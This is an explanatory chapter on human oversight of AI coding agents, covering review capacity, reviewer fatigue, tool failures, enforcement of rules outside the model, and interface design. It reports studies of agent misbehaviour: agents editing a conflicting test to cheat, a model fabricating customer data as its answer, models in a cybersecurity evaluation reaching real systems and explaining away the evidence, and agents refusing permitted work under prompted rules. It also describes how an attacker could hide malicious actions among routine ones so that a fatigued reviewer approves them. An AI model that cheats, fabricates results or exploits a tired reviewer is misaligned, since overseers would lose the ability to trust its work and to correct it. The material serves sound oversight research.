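The reviewer could also insist on 15 minutes per change. They would then finish 32 changes in an eight-hour day and leave eight unreviewed, and after four days they would be a day behind. With a release waiting, somebody would probably start approving changes unread. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) lists oversight that saturates faster than people can intervene as one way that groups of agents can fail.

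### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses data on 802 developers and 196,212 changes at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced that engineers should use AI to double their merged changes within a year. The 564 developers with at least three active months averaged 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

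The number of changes grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The median change also grew, from 35 lines to 61. A reviewer who read everything would have had roughly three and a half times as much code to read.

| Share of changes | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
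| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

If human coverage was still 89% in early 2025, the number of changes that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment doubled.

He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, but even an unchanged rate would be weak evidence of quality. The rate reflects reviewers' decisions, and a reviewer who approves everything without reading it produces a very high merge rate.

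Reverts, which are changes that undo an earlier change, are more informative because they happen after review. Their share of all changes fell slightly. If busier reviewers had let through many changes that immediately broke the product, engineers would have had to undo more of them. The figure is therefore reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, and He and colleagues claim no more than that. A fault adds to the revert rate only if somebody notices it, traces it to a particular change and undoes that change instead of patching the fault. A refund rule that overpays customers by a few cents could go unnoticed for months. A steady revert rate also does not rule out a higher miss rate, since the agents may have made fewer errors over the same period.

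However, bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all changes, and the researchers had no records showing whether the fixes repaired old or new faults. They found that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The company was also an unusually favourable place for AI coding, with unlimited tool budgets and many new repositories.

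*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) also reports a decline in human review, based on public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. Among changes by people who run fleets of agents, the share reviewed by someone other than the author fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. For changes with no trace of AI, it stayed at about 80%. In repositories that were active throughout, the share for people who run fleets fell only to 40%, so some of the drop probably comes from newer projects that review less of their code.

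### When more checking makes a system less safe

A cautious company might respond by sending more of the agent's work to people. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models how this could backfire. A guard, which is software that scores the risk of each action the agent proposes, lets low-scoring actions through and sends the rest to a reviewer. The reviewer catches every dangerous action until they have done C reviews. From then on, each further review lowers their chance of catching one by two percentage points, down to a floor of 20%:

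chance of catching a dangerous action at review number n = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

In a hypothetical day, there are 100 actions, 10 of them dangerous, and the reviewer has capacity for 25. The guard is decent but imperfect, and the dangerous actions are spread evenly through the reviewer's queue.

| Actions sent to the reviewer | Dangerous actions the guard lets through | Dangerous actions the reviewer misses | Total |
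|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 0 | 6.0 |
| 40 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

Safety is highest when an intermediate share of actions goes to the reviewer, which gives the inverted U. Turan ran the same formula on 125 coding-agent actions, chosen to be hard and labelled by hand. With a reviewer capacity of 25, sending everything to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous actions through, while the best policy sent 64% of all actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. With a capacity of 50, sending everything let 39% of the dangerous actions through, while the best policy sent 72% of all actions and let 22% of the dangerous ones through.

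The result depends on two features of the set-up. First, the guard has to be better than chance at picking out dangerous actions. If it chose at random, sending everything to the reviewer would be best, because the reviewer's catch rate never falls below 20% and every extra review would catch something. Second, the order of the queue matters, because routine reviews do harm in the model only by using up attention before a dangerous action arrives. An engineer with forty finished changes can review the riskiest first, so the routine reviews at the end don't reduce safety. A developer who approves an agent's actions live can't do this, because the actions arrive one at a time.

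An attacker could exploit reviewer fatigue during live review. In Turan's simulation, if the guard forwards 88% of routine actions to a tired reviewer, a malicious action hidden among 50 harmless ones gets through 40% of the time. If the guard forwards only 26%, the attack fails until there are about 100 harmless actions.

All of these results come from a simulation. Turan assumed the shape of the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to data from people, and acknowledges this limitation. In the formula, reviewers make no errors when fresh and do not recover after a lunch break.

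Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the closest test with people. The company paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Testers stopped the command 13.6% of the time overall. The rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

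The decline fits Turan's idea, but his model assumes that a fresh reviewer misses nothing, and these testers missed 83% before they had much reason to be tired. If that is typical, cutting the number of prompts would raise the catch rate only from 5% to 17%. The difference between early and late catch rates may also overstate fatigue, because people who reach fifty prompts in a session may have been clicking faster from the start.

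Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was making an automatic check the default in place of manual approval. That check blocked 89% of the same commands, but the published comparison lacks a false-alarm rate for either the check or the testers, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The testers were also working in a mock environment where a bad command could not hurt them. Even so, the study has a large error count with a planted fault, which most studies of oversight lack.

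Users of Claude Code reject about 3% of permission prompts in ordinary work. If the testers rejected harmless prompts at the same rate, their d′ would be about 0.8 and their threshold c about 1.5. This would mean they could tell dangerous commands from safe ones to some degree, but refused a command only when they were very suspicious of it.

### How many agents one person can supervise

Researchers who worked on robot teams in the early 2000s, among them Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, had a simple formula for this, which they called fan-out:

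number of machines = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a machine can work usefully without attention, and interaction time is how long a person needs to get it going again. If an agent works alone for 20 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of a developer's time, the developer can supervise 20/5 + 1 = 5 agents. Later versions of this formula add waiting time to the denominator, including the time a person needs to remember what a machine was doing. If remembering takes the developer another 5 minutes at each switch, the number of agents drops to 20/10 + 1 = 3.

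Better agents can work alone for longer, but under the formula this lets one person run more of them only if review time grows proportionally less. With code, a longer session usually leaves more to check. If the agent works for an hour instead of 20 minutes and the review takes 15 minutes instead of 5, the formula still gives 5 agents. The formula also calculates how many agents a person can keep busy, without accounting for safety. While the developer attends to one agent, a fault in another can go unnoticed, and that delay counts towards detection time.

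Developers seem to have moved from approving actions to watching for problems. Digital Watch, citing Anthropic's data, reports that experienced users are less likely to approve each step but interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic also found that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts, and that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool.

When an action needs approval, it waits until the developer answers the prompt, so a slow response only delays the work. A developer who relies on interrupting must act within the time the inequality allows, every time. Experienced users may interrupt more often because they notice more, but without a count of the faults they didn't interrupt, we can't tell from the interruption rate whether they are safer.

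The kind of decision a person has to make also matters. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of the plan rejections must reflect taste, but a plan covers a whole piece of work in one decision, and people apparently stop to read it.

### People in a hurry

A hurried reviewer might rely more on the agent's own account of its work. In 2022, Tobias Rieger and Dietrich Manzey tested a similar situation in two experiments. People searched X-ray images of luggage, with or without an automated aid, and had half as long for some images as for others. The shorter time led to worse decisions among people who had no aid and people who got the aid's advice before looking for themselves, but not among those who got the advice after their own inspection. In both experiments, people working with the aid mostly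 did worse than the aid would have done alone.

This gives the refund team a reason to look at the changed lines before reading the agent's summary, particularly when time is short. But an X-ray can be read in seconds and has a definite answer, and nobody knows how much of the benefit would remain in a ten-minute code review.

Evidence from real code review is harder to interpret. Yu and colleagues considered three explanations for reviewers' rising approval of agents' changes, one of which was a growing backlog. If backlog led directly to approval, the changes that waited longest should have been the most likely to be approved. The correlation between waiting time and approval was 0.08, which is indistinguishable from chance. This is weak evidence against the explanation, since waiting time is a poor measure of how rushed a review was. A change can sit overnight and then be reviewed for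 either thirty seconds or an hour.

### Deadlines and computing limits for a model

A shortage of time affects a model only through limits in the scaffold or words in the prompt. The scaffold can cap the text the model generates while reasoning, cap the number of actions in a session, or stop waiting for a slow tool after a set time. These limits reduce the work the agent can do. A sentence such as "we release at noon" does not, so an agent that skips the tests after reading it could still have run them.

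An experiment that changes both at once can't tell a deployer which one to fix. Researchers would need four versions of the same tasks:

| | No deadline in the prompt | Deadline in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Plenty of steps | Ordinary performance | Effect of the wording |
| Few steps | Effect of less computation | Both together |

The resulting failures may also differ. An agent that runs out of steps tends to leave work that a reviewer can see is unfinished, while one that responds to the wording may skip part of the task and hand over something that looks complete.

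The experiments so far cover parts of this table. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, gave agents short programming tasks in which one of five tests contradicted the instructions. One task asked for a function that identifies leap years, and the faulty test expected 1900 to be one. Agents could leave that test failing, which was the honest choice, or cheat by editing the test or writing code that returned the wrong answer for 1900 alone. Every agent read that this was its fourth attempt and that the team lead had criticised the first three. Among agents whose scripted teammate stayed silent, 62.9% cheated.

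That figure doesn't isolate the effect of the pressure, because every agent received it. Ozer and colleagues chose the wording because, in an earlier study, it was the only kind of pressure they tried that raised cheating. Cheating rates in that study ranged from 0% for some models to 100% for another, so the choice of model mattered at least as much as the prompt. All the agents in the later experiment had the same limit of 20 turns, so differences in the computation allowed don't affect the comparison. But the pressure came from a history of failure and criticism, not a deadline, so a deployer can't assume that mentioning the noon release would have the same effect.

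*PropensityBench* (2025) tests deadlines more directly. It describes the time remaining at eleven levels, from no relevant deadline (level 0) to a deadline that has already passed (level 10), and uses a similar scale for cuts in the time allotted to the task. The graded levels let researchers see whether violations climb steadily or jump at some point, which a single urgent prompt would not reveal. Because the levels are written descriptions, they vary the wording of the task rather than the computation available to the model.

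*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) reports preliminary tests in which either longer tasks or less dependable tools led agents to break more constraints. Agents' compliance fell more for requirements the user had spelled out than for common-sense ones, so an agent could still produce a plausible travel plan that ignored the user's instructions. The researchers call these conditions pressure, but the drop would look much the same if the tasks had simply become harder, since a longer task also gives an agent more to keep track of and more chances to make mistakes.

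Wording can change how much a model checks even when its resources stay the same, as happened in Lijo's experiment with understated error rates. A company can test whether urgency also affects how much its coding agent checks by adding "this is needed by noon" to half of a set of refund tasks, keeping the step limit the same, and counting how often the agent skips the tests in each half.

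## Tool access and permissions

A coding agent with plenty of time and steps still can't test its refund change unless the company lets it run the tests. It runs them through a tool, which is a function in the scaffold that the model can call to read a file, query a database or execute code. With a tool, the agent can also check how the database stores delivery charges instead of guessing. But tools increase the damage an error can do. A wrong command sent to the live payments database takes effect immediately, whereas a wrong refund rule in a proposed change has no effect until someone approves it.

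Giving an agent more permissions can make it more accurate but increase the average time spent repairing its changes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 8% of the agent's changes are faulty when it can't read the database, and each fault takes an hour to repair. The average repair time is then 4.8 minutes per change. Permission to read the database lowers the error rate to 4% and the average repair time to 2.4 minutes. Permission to write to it as well lowers the error rate to 3%, but one fault in ten now damages customer records and takes 40 hours to repair, so the average rises to 8.8 minutes.

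### One tool call from start to finish

An agent that needs last month's total refunds for the south-west region chooses a tool, writes the arguments, waits while the tool runs, reads the result and decides what to do next. Most of the failures below come from 900 recorded runs that Roig (2025) analysed by hand in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*

An agent may choose the wrong tool. In 9 of 30 runs of one task, a model tried to open a local file with a tool for fetching web pages. Poor tool names and descriptions make such mistakes more likely. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) examined servers that offer tools to models through the Model Context Protocol, a common connection standard. Repeated tool names affected about 73% of these servers, and the quality of a tool's description changed how likely a model was to select it.

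The arguments in a tool call can be wrong in form or content. One model left out a closing bracket and failed to correct it in 19 further attempts. Models also queried a table called "orders" when its name was "enterprise_orders". Both mistakes produce an error message, but a wrongly guessed filter value often doesn't. If the database has no region called "SW", the query runs normally and returns nothing.

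A tool call can fail because the tool is down or the agent lacks permission. A timeout is harder to interpret, because the action may have gone through before the connection failed. An agent that repeats a refund request after a timeout could pay the customer twice, unless the payment system detects the duplicate.

A tool can return a false result that doesn't look like an error. In one task, Llama 4 Maverick often guessed a column name, and its code reported an average customer age of 0. It recovered from errors like this in 21 of its 22 successful runs, typically by reading its output and realising that the age was impossible. An incorrect refund total of 0 would be more dangerous because a real total could be 0.

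After a visible failure, an agent should retry, correct the call, or stop and tell the user, depending on the cause. A busy server may respond to a second request, an empty field has to be filled in, and a call refused for lack of permission will be refused again. Agents often recover by themselves. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) identified 1,403 errors in recorded computer and web tasks, of which the agents resolved 725 (52%) on their own, often within a few steps. In the web tasks, which used a different model and scaffold, they resolved only 66 of 201.

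Duan and colleagues conclude that supervisors should save their interventions for errors the agent is unlikely to fix. That would reduce interruptions, but a supervisor also has to consider what the agent could do while they wait. The supervisor can give an agent a few more steps if it has typed a city into the wrong box, but needs to step in right away if it has started sending refunds, even if it is good at noticing its mistakes.

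### Guessing, distraction and post-training

The 900 runs cover three models, ten scenarios and 30 runs of each combination. The agents had 29 tools, could use one per round and had at most 20 rounds. Four of the scenarios show how unevenly the models performed:

| Task | Granite 4 Small | Llama 4 Maverick | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count customers and average their ages from one data file | 0 of 30 | 22 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
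| Answer six questions from four data files | 1 of 30 | 2 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Answer one question from a database with four tables | 13 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Answer one question from a database with six tables, three of them irrelevant | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

Granite failed the first task every time because it read the file and estimated the answers, which Roig calls "eye-balling", instead of using its Python tool to calculate them exactly. It did better on the database questions, possibly because having "sqlite" in the tools' names made them easier to match to the task. A deployer who finds an agent guessing should check whether it uses the tools it has before adding more.

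Irrelevant tables misled all three models. DeepSeek failed ten runs of the last task, each time because it used a product price from a table it didn't need, although the order amount was already the revenue. Roig attributes this to a tendency to treat everything in view as relevant. These failures are good evidence of distraction, but the results don't measure how much the extra tables reduced performance, because the four-table task also asked a different question, which was harder for Granite. The company could measure this for the refund agent by running the same tasks with access to every table and then with access only to the payments tables.

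The study also compares the effects of training and model size. DeepSeek V3.1 scored 92.2% on the full benchmark of 19 scenarios, while DeepSeek V3, which has the same architecture, scored 59.4%. Granite scored 58.5% with about a twentieth of the parameters. Roig attributes V3.1's higher score to post-training for agent work, which taught it to check values and recover from errors. Comparing the two DeepSeek models comes close to isolating the effect of one stage of training, but developers don't publish enough about their methods to show which part made the difference.

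Short instructions could prevent some of the models' errors. When the task included an instruction to inspect the database's structure first, Granite's score on an otherwise similar question rose from 13 to 30 out of 30. DeepSeek's score on a set of six questions rose from 53% to 88% with the same instruction and a second one to answer zero if a company wasn't in the database. Without the second instruction, it had sometimes reported figures for a similarly named company. Most of its remaining failures involved missing order statuses, which the instructions didn't mention.

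Roig works for the company that built the benchmark. The models date from 2025 and ran without extended reasoning, and the grading was so strict that DeepSeek failed three times for dropping full stops. The success rates are therefore a poor guide to current agents, but the kinds of failure are more useful as a list of things to test.

### Commands and error messages

Software engineers have long designed tools for human programmers. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-agent*, asked whether a language model needs different ones. They gave GPT-4 Turbo a small set of commands for searching, viewing and editing code, and tested it on 300 real software faults. It fixed 18.0% of them, compared with 11.0% when it had only the ordinary Linux command line. They then changed one part of the design at a time:

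| Change to the design | Faults fixed |
|---|---|
| None | 18.0% |
| No check for syntax errors when editing | 15.0% |
| No special editing command | 10.3% |
| File viewer shows 30 lines instead of 100 | 14.3% |
| File viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% |
| No special search commands | 15.7% |
| Search results appear one at a time | 12.0% |

The last version copied the way people search in a text editor, and it did worse than having no search commands. A person stops at the first useful match, but the agent tended to go through every match until it ran out of money or context. Yang and colleagues recommend simple commands that do a lot in one step, short but informative feedback, and guardrails that catch errors before they spread. The smaller differences in the table are uncertain, since three percentage points is only nine faults.

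SWE-agent's syntax check rejected broken edits and showed the agent what was wrong. An attempt to edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but after one failed edit the chance fell to 57.2%. Some of that drop must arise because difficult edits are more likely to fail, but the drop still gives a supervisor a reason to look at a session after the first failure rather than wait for more.

Newer models may need less help of this kind. *SWE-MILE* (2026) describes a later scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, that returns to the plain command line and lets the model combine commands. Error messages still matter, according to *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026). The study tested 13 open models and varied where the same error text appeared in the conversation. When a temporary error stayed in the tool's own output, the right response was to retry the call, but five of six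 models did so at most 37% of the time.

Woo and colleagues built software that adds a message after a failed tool call, in the position where the user's messages appear. The message repeats the error and includes advice on whether to retry, correct the call or stop. On a benchmark of tool failures, success on explicit errors rose by 14.2 percentage points for small models and 10.5 for larger ones. The models were following advice, so the gain doesn't show that they became better at diagnosing errors. Deleting the failed call from the conversation made Llama models much worse at stopping when they should. The software avoided this problem by leaving the call in place.

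The software made no measurable difference on a second benchmark, which mixed visible failures with silently corrupted data. That benchmark had only 24 tasks, but the result is plausible because better error messages can't help when no error appears, as with the refund total of zero.

### Rules in the prompt and rules outside the model

A company can write "never issue a refund before approval" in the agent's prompt, or it can put software between the agent and the refund tool that blocks unapproved refunds. The first method depends on the model reading and applying the rule each time. With the second, an unapproved refund fails even if the model attempts it.

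*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes ContrAgent, a system that turns each rule into a small state machine that processes the agent's tool calls in order. The machine for a refund rule starts in a state that forbids refunds, and an approval moves it to a state that allows them up to a limit. If the limit is $42 and the agent requests $50, the software blocks the call before it runs and returns the reason to the agent. Depending on the rule, it can also substitute a safe action or pass the decision to a person.

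They tested it on operating procedures from seven kinds of customer service, including banking and healthcare, with 40 tasks in each. Success is the share of permitted tasks the agent completed, and safety is the share of forbidden tasks it was correctly kept from completing. The figures are averages over three trials with Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| How the rules apply | Success | Safety | Extra time per task |
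|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 91% | 32% | – |
| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 seconds |
| A second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 seconds |
| Enforced outside the model | 90% | 98% | 0.1 seconds |

The prompt was nearly as safe as enforcement, but it led the agent to refuse a good deal of permitted work. Refusals increased with the number of rules. The prompted agent completed 87% of permitted tasks with one or two rules and 18% with ten or more. Under enforcement, the success rate stayed at 77% or above regardless of the number of rules.

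Enforcement was also more consistent. Its results in any one domain varied by at most 0.4 percentage points between trials, compared with 2 to 4 points when a model applied the rules. With a cheaper model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, safety fell from 94% to 45% when the rules were in the prompt, but stayed at 98% when they were enforced. A company that relies on the prompt would have to measure safety again every time it switched models. Enforcement doesn't make a weak agent competent, though. Even with enforcement, the success rate fell from 90% to 68% on the cheaper model.

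These tests suit enforcement well because the procedures are explicit and a program can check compliance from the tool calls. In recordings of 23 models breaking the procedures, the same rules caught only about 75% of the unsafe runs. Xiao and colleagues attribute the missed runs to missing rules, not to errors in applying them. Sponsio Labs, one of the researchers' affiliations, publishes the software from which ContrAgent derives.

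A program that reads tool calls also can't judge what a message means, so it wouldn't stop the agent from politely misleading a customer. It also depends on the scaffold to report every call accurately. ContrAgent can withhold a tool's result from the agent, but withholding it doesn't undo what the tool has already done. In the refund example, a spending limit stops a single $50 payment, but the reviewer still has to catch a faulty rule that overpays ten thousand customers by $3 each.

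### Actual and intended access

Permissions protect a system only if they match what the deployer believes it has set. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed such a failure. The company's prompt told its models they were in a simulation without internet access, but because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner, the environment did have access, and neither party knew. In six test runs, models reached three organisations' real systems, mostly treating them as part of the exercise.

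Anthropic found the six runs by reviewing 141,006 runs. Events this rare are easy to miss in spot checks, so a random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including any of them. The earliest dated from April, about three months before the review. Anthropic writes that checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the logs live would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

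The false statement in the prompt was itself harmful because it gave the models a reason to dismiss signs that the systems were real. In a follow-up post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic advises testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation and to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet"), which still apply when the configuration is wrong. The post also faults the models for explaining away evidence and taking harmful actions to finish a narrow task, so correct settings would not have removed every cause.

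### What the supervisor can check and undo

Supervisors need tools to check an agent's work, but a company can easily give the agent better ones than the reviewer has. Suppose an agent changes a shop's refund code and mistakenly makes it refund delivery charges. A reviewer who can only read the code has to work out its effects in their head, while one who can run it on last month's orders would see the delivery charges being refunded. The reviewer also needs some tests that the agent didn't write, because the agent's tests may contain the same misunderstanding as its code.

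Reviewers with access to source data can check a claim instead of judging whether it sounds right. THERP's tables assign a lower miss rate to checkers who have written material, and Lijo's AI reviewer missed errors only when it hadn't looked up the relevant line. How the screen presents evidence is a separate matter, but it can only show data the reviewer has permission to open.

Logs show what the agent did, which can differ from its own account. In one run Roig analysed, the model Maverick couldn't get its code to work, so it made up 100 customers with an average age of 35.5 and saved them as the answer. A reviewer with the log could see that no calculation had produced those numbers. But a single log ran to tens of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that models process), and when the researchers had AI models analyse the logs, the explanations were convincing but often failed under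 scrutiny. A deployer who gives supervisors AI summaries of logs should also give them access to the original entries.

Automatic rule checks can narrow the search. ContrAgent reports the rule, the action, and whether the agent or its environment broke the agreement. But the number of violations can be misleading. In one set of recorded customer-service conversations, Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke at least one rule in nearly every task it completed, mostly by writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. A supervisor looking for wrong refunds would have to filter out violations of that rule first.

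A stop function has to work before harm becomes irreversible. Anthropic now uses a monitor in its own high-risk tests that blocks a suspicious tool call before it runs, ends the task and then alerts a person. The person has time to decide what to do because the task has already stopped. A stop button that only closes the agent's session is weaker, since a job the agent has already started, such as a refund, may continue.

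Permission to undo an agent's changes is separate from permission to stop the agent, and different people may hold them. If the reviewer can stop the agent but only a database engineer can restore the old refund rule, the engineer's response time adds to the delay in correcting the error. The company can time each step in a drill by putting a harmless wrong rule into a test copy of the system, ordering a stop, and restoring the previous version. It should also check what the restoration doesn't reverse, because a backup can restore a customer's record but can't recover money that has reached their bank.

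## Interface support

A reviewer who can open every file and log may still approve the refund change from a two-line summary, because the screen shows the summary first. A good interface would show the changed lines, the commands the agent ran, and evidence that the change is right, such as refunds recalculated for last month's orders. It would point the reviewer to whatever most needs checking, perhaps the treatment of delivery charges, and make it easy to reject, edit or undo the change. Software practitioners interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cared about whether they could undo an agent's action and work out afterwards what had happened, as well as whether the agent was allowed to take it.

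### What each form of approval hides

Developers oversee agents at several points, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). They set limits beforehand, plan the work with the agent, watch it in progress and review the result. The usual forms of approval and display each suit some of these points better than others:

| Form | Main cost | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
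| Approving each step | An interruption for every action | How harmless steps combine into a harmful result |
| Approving a plan | Careful reading before any work exists | Choices the agent makes while carrying out the plan |
| Reading a summary | Little time | Mistakes in execution and anything the agent left out |
| Reading the full trace of actions | A lot of time | Small errors, which get lost in the volume |
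| Responding to alerts | Little time until an alert arrives | Any problem the alerting software misses |

Suppose an agent asks to copy a customer list into a shared folder and, twenty steps later, asks to give a supplier access to that folder. Each request could look reasonable by itself. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information a person needs to judge an action may not be in the action on the screen. The interface could help here by listing the folder's contents in the prompt, but not by showing more prompts.

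A deployer can reduce the number of confirmation prompts by exempting safe actions. In *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for running scientific computing jobs, agents can read logs and documentation freely. By default, they can also change files in the user's own project, but they need confirmation for riskier changes elsewhere and every time they submit a job.

Users can also set rules in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three ways of supervising an AI assistant among 113 people without software backgrounds. Everyone supervised the same simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action, and another had a model review them. The third group set rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting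 something.

The rules lowered the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but people using them blocked a smaller share of the unwanted actions than people who reviewed each action, by 20.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The rules also didn't reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent setting them. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and of the 148 unwanted actions that went through, 133 did so because a person approved them when asked. People who have written a rule may feel that they have already dealt with the risk, but the experiment can't confirm this because the arrangements differed in several ways.

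Approving a plan gives the user one larger decision to make, and Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single permission requests. But a plan can't include what the agent has yet to find out. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies. In the first, 12 employees of a technology company used Magentic-UI, a web agent that lets people edit its plan and watch its browser. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. Users could not have foreseen the estimate by reviewing a sensible plan to look up the prices.

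### Defects that pass the tests

A green "all checks passed" message is very persuasive to code reviewers, and *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) tested what happens when it is misleading. Each of the 36 participants used a coding agent for six short Python tasks, in two rounds of three. In each round, one of the agent's solutions was correct, one had a defect that the automatic checks missed, and one failed the checks and included a comment explaining the problem. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

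In one task with a silent defect, the agent's code for totalling members' bills ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A test with one charge and an equal refund would expose the error, since the balance should be zero. Nine of 12 participants fixed it, but only 1 of 12 fixed a scheduling program that wrongly merged back-to-back classes. Across all tasks with silent defects, participants fixed 28 of 71 (39%).

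The detection and confidence figures cover only the silent defects. Dissanayake and colleagues report that participants readily identified the visible failures, but in those cases a comment named the fault and participants couldn't move on until the checks passed. Comparing visible failures with silent defects therefore shows how much a clear failure signal helps, but not how watchful people are without one.

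The researchers measured oversight in three ways. Perceived oversight is how confident people are in the result and how thoroughly they think they checked it, both rated from 1 to 5. Behavioural oversight is what they do to check, such as reading the code, returning to the requirements or running a test. Effective oversight is whether they find and fix the defect. The measures often disagreed:

| | Defect fixed | Defect missed |
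|---|---|---|
| Average confidence, first round | 4.30 | 4.12 |
| Average confidence, second round | 4.22 | 3.94 |
| Average thoroughness rating | 4.14 | 3.49 |
| Average time on the task | 10.8 minutes | 5.8 minutes |
| Share of time without typing | 62% | 43% |

Of the 43 missed defects, 34 (79%) came with a confidence rating of 4 or 5, so a box with the question "Are you confident in this change?" would have caught few of them. Thoroughness ratings were more informative, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. Among the 16 people who caught one silent defect and missed another, the average thoroughness rating was 0.93 points higher for the task in which they caught the defect.

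The logs show where the checking failed:

| How the check ended | Tasks |
|---|---|
| No check beyond the required one | 6 |
| General checks only, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| A test of a specific risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Evidence of the defect, which the participant didn't recognise | 5 |
| Defect recognised but not fixed | 4 |
| Defect fixed after a targeted check | 26 |
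| Defect fixed another way | 2 |

People did more than the required check in 65 of the 71 tasks, so a manager who counted tests would have seen plenty of activity. But more than half of the misses came from general checks that were unlikely to expose the fault. This suggests that an interface should list the requirements that no test has covered, which Dissanayake and colleagues propose but did not try.

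Wearable sensors were much less useful. Smart glasses recorded where people looked, and a watch recorded heart activity and breathing. On average, people who fixed a defect moved their eyes less often and over shorter distances, but these patterns did not hold consistently when the researchers compared each person's successes with their own failures. The watch data did not distinguish fixed from missed defects, and the pulse signal from the glasses was too noisy to use. A company therefore has little reason to expect sensors to detect when a reviewer has stopped paying attention.

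A visible failure may make people more careful, though perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people. Performance improved from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants saw their earlier results. One participant said that seeing the results had made them suspect a trap in the questions.

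Four of every six solutions were faulty, so participants had more reason to be suspicious than a reviewer whose agent is nearly always right. But they knew that no customer depended on the code, and one said the tasks felt too unimportant to check carefully. The first difference would lower the miss rate and the second would raise it, so the 61% miss rate is a poor estimate of the rate in ordinary code review.

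### Traces and checklists

A trace records the agent's actions, usually with its stated reasons and screenshots. It contains the detail a reviewer needs to find an error, but people in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study found Magentic-UI's trace long and repetitive. The researchers then built three shorter displays by hand: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a written summary with links to screenshots, and a checklist of the task's requirements with the agent's assumptions listed below it. Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, used the displays to judge finished answers:

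| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | All answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 57% | 391 seconds |
| Summary with links | 52% | 63% | 390 seconds |
| Checklist | 65% | 77% | 525 seconds |

Each display came with different questions, so question difficulty may explain part of the difference between displays. The participants' explanations are more informative, because people who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake, since an agent can visit the right website, open the right page and still copy the wrong price.

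The researchers next combined the checklist with the full trace and tested it on 12 new people. The display marked each requirement with a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if the agent couldn't confirm it, and a red cross if the agent had contradicted it. People could click a requirement to see the evidence in the trace. Each person judged four answers with this display and four with the original trace, and half the answers in each set were wrong.

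People made 37 correct judgments out of 48 (77%) with the checklist and 35 out of 48 (73%) with the original trace. The published averages imply that they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the two extra correct judgments came from rejecting fewer right answers. With the checklist, their average confidence in the wrong answers they accepted rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. They also took less time to recognise a wrong answer, averaging 230 seconds instead of 271, although with so few people that difference could be chance.

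The ticks may have caused some of the false confidence. The researchers copied the agent's claims into the checklist, so requirements it wrongly claimed to have met got green ticks. A checklist written by the agent would have the same flaw. For the refund change, a tick beside "delivery charges excluded" is useful if it comes from a test on last month's orders, but not if it only repeats the agent's summary.

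### Finding the decisions worth checking

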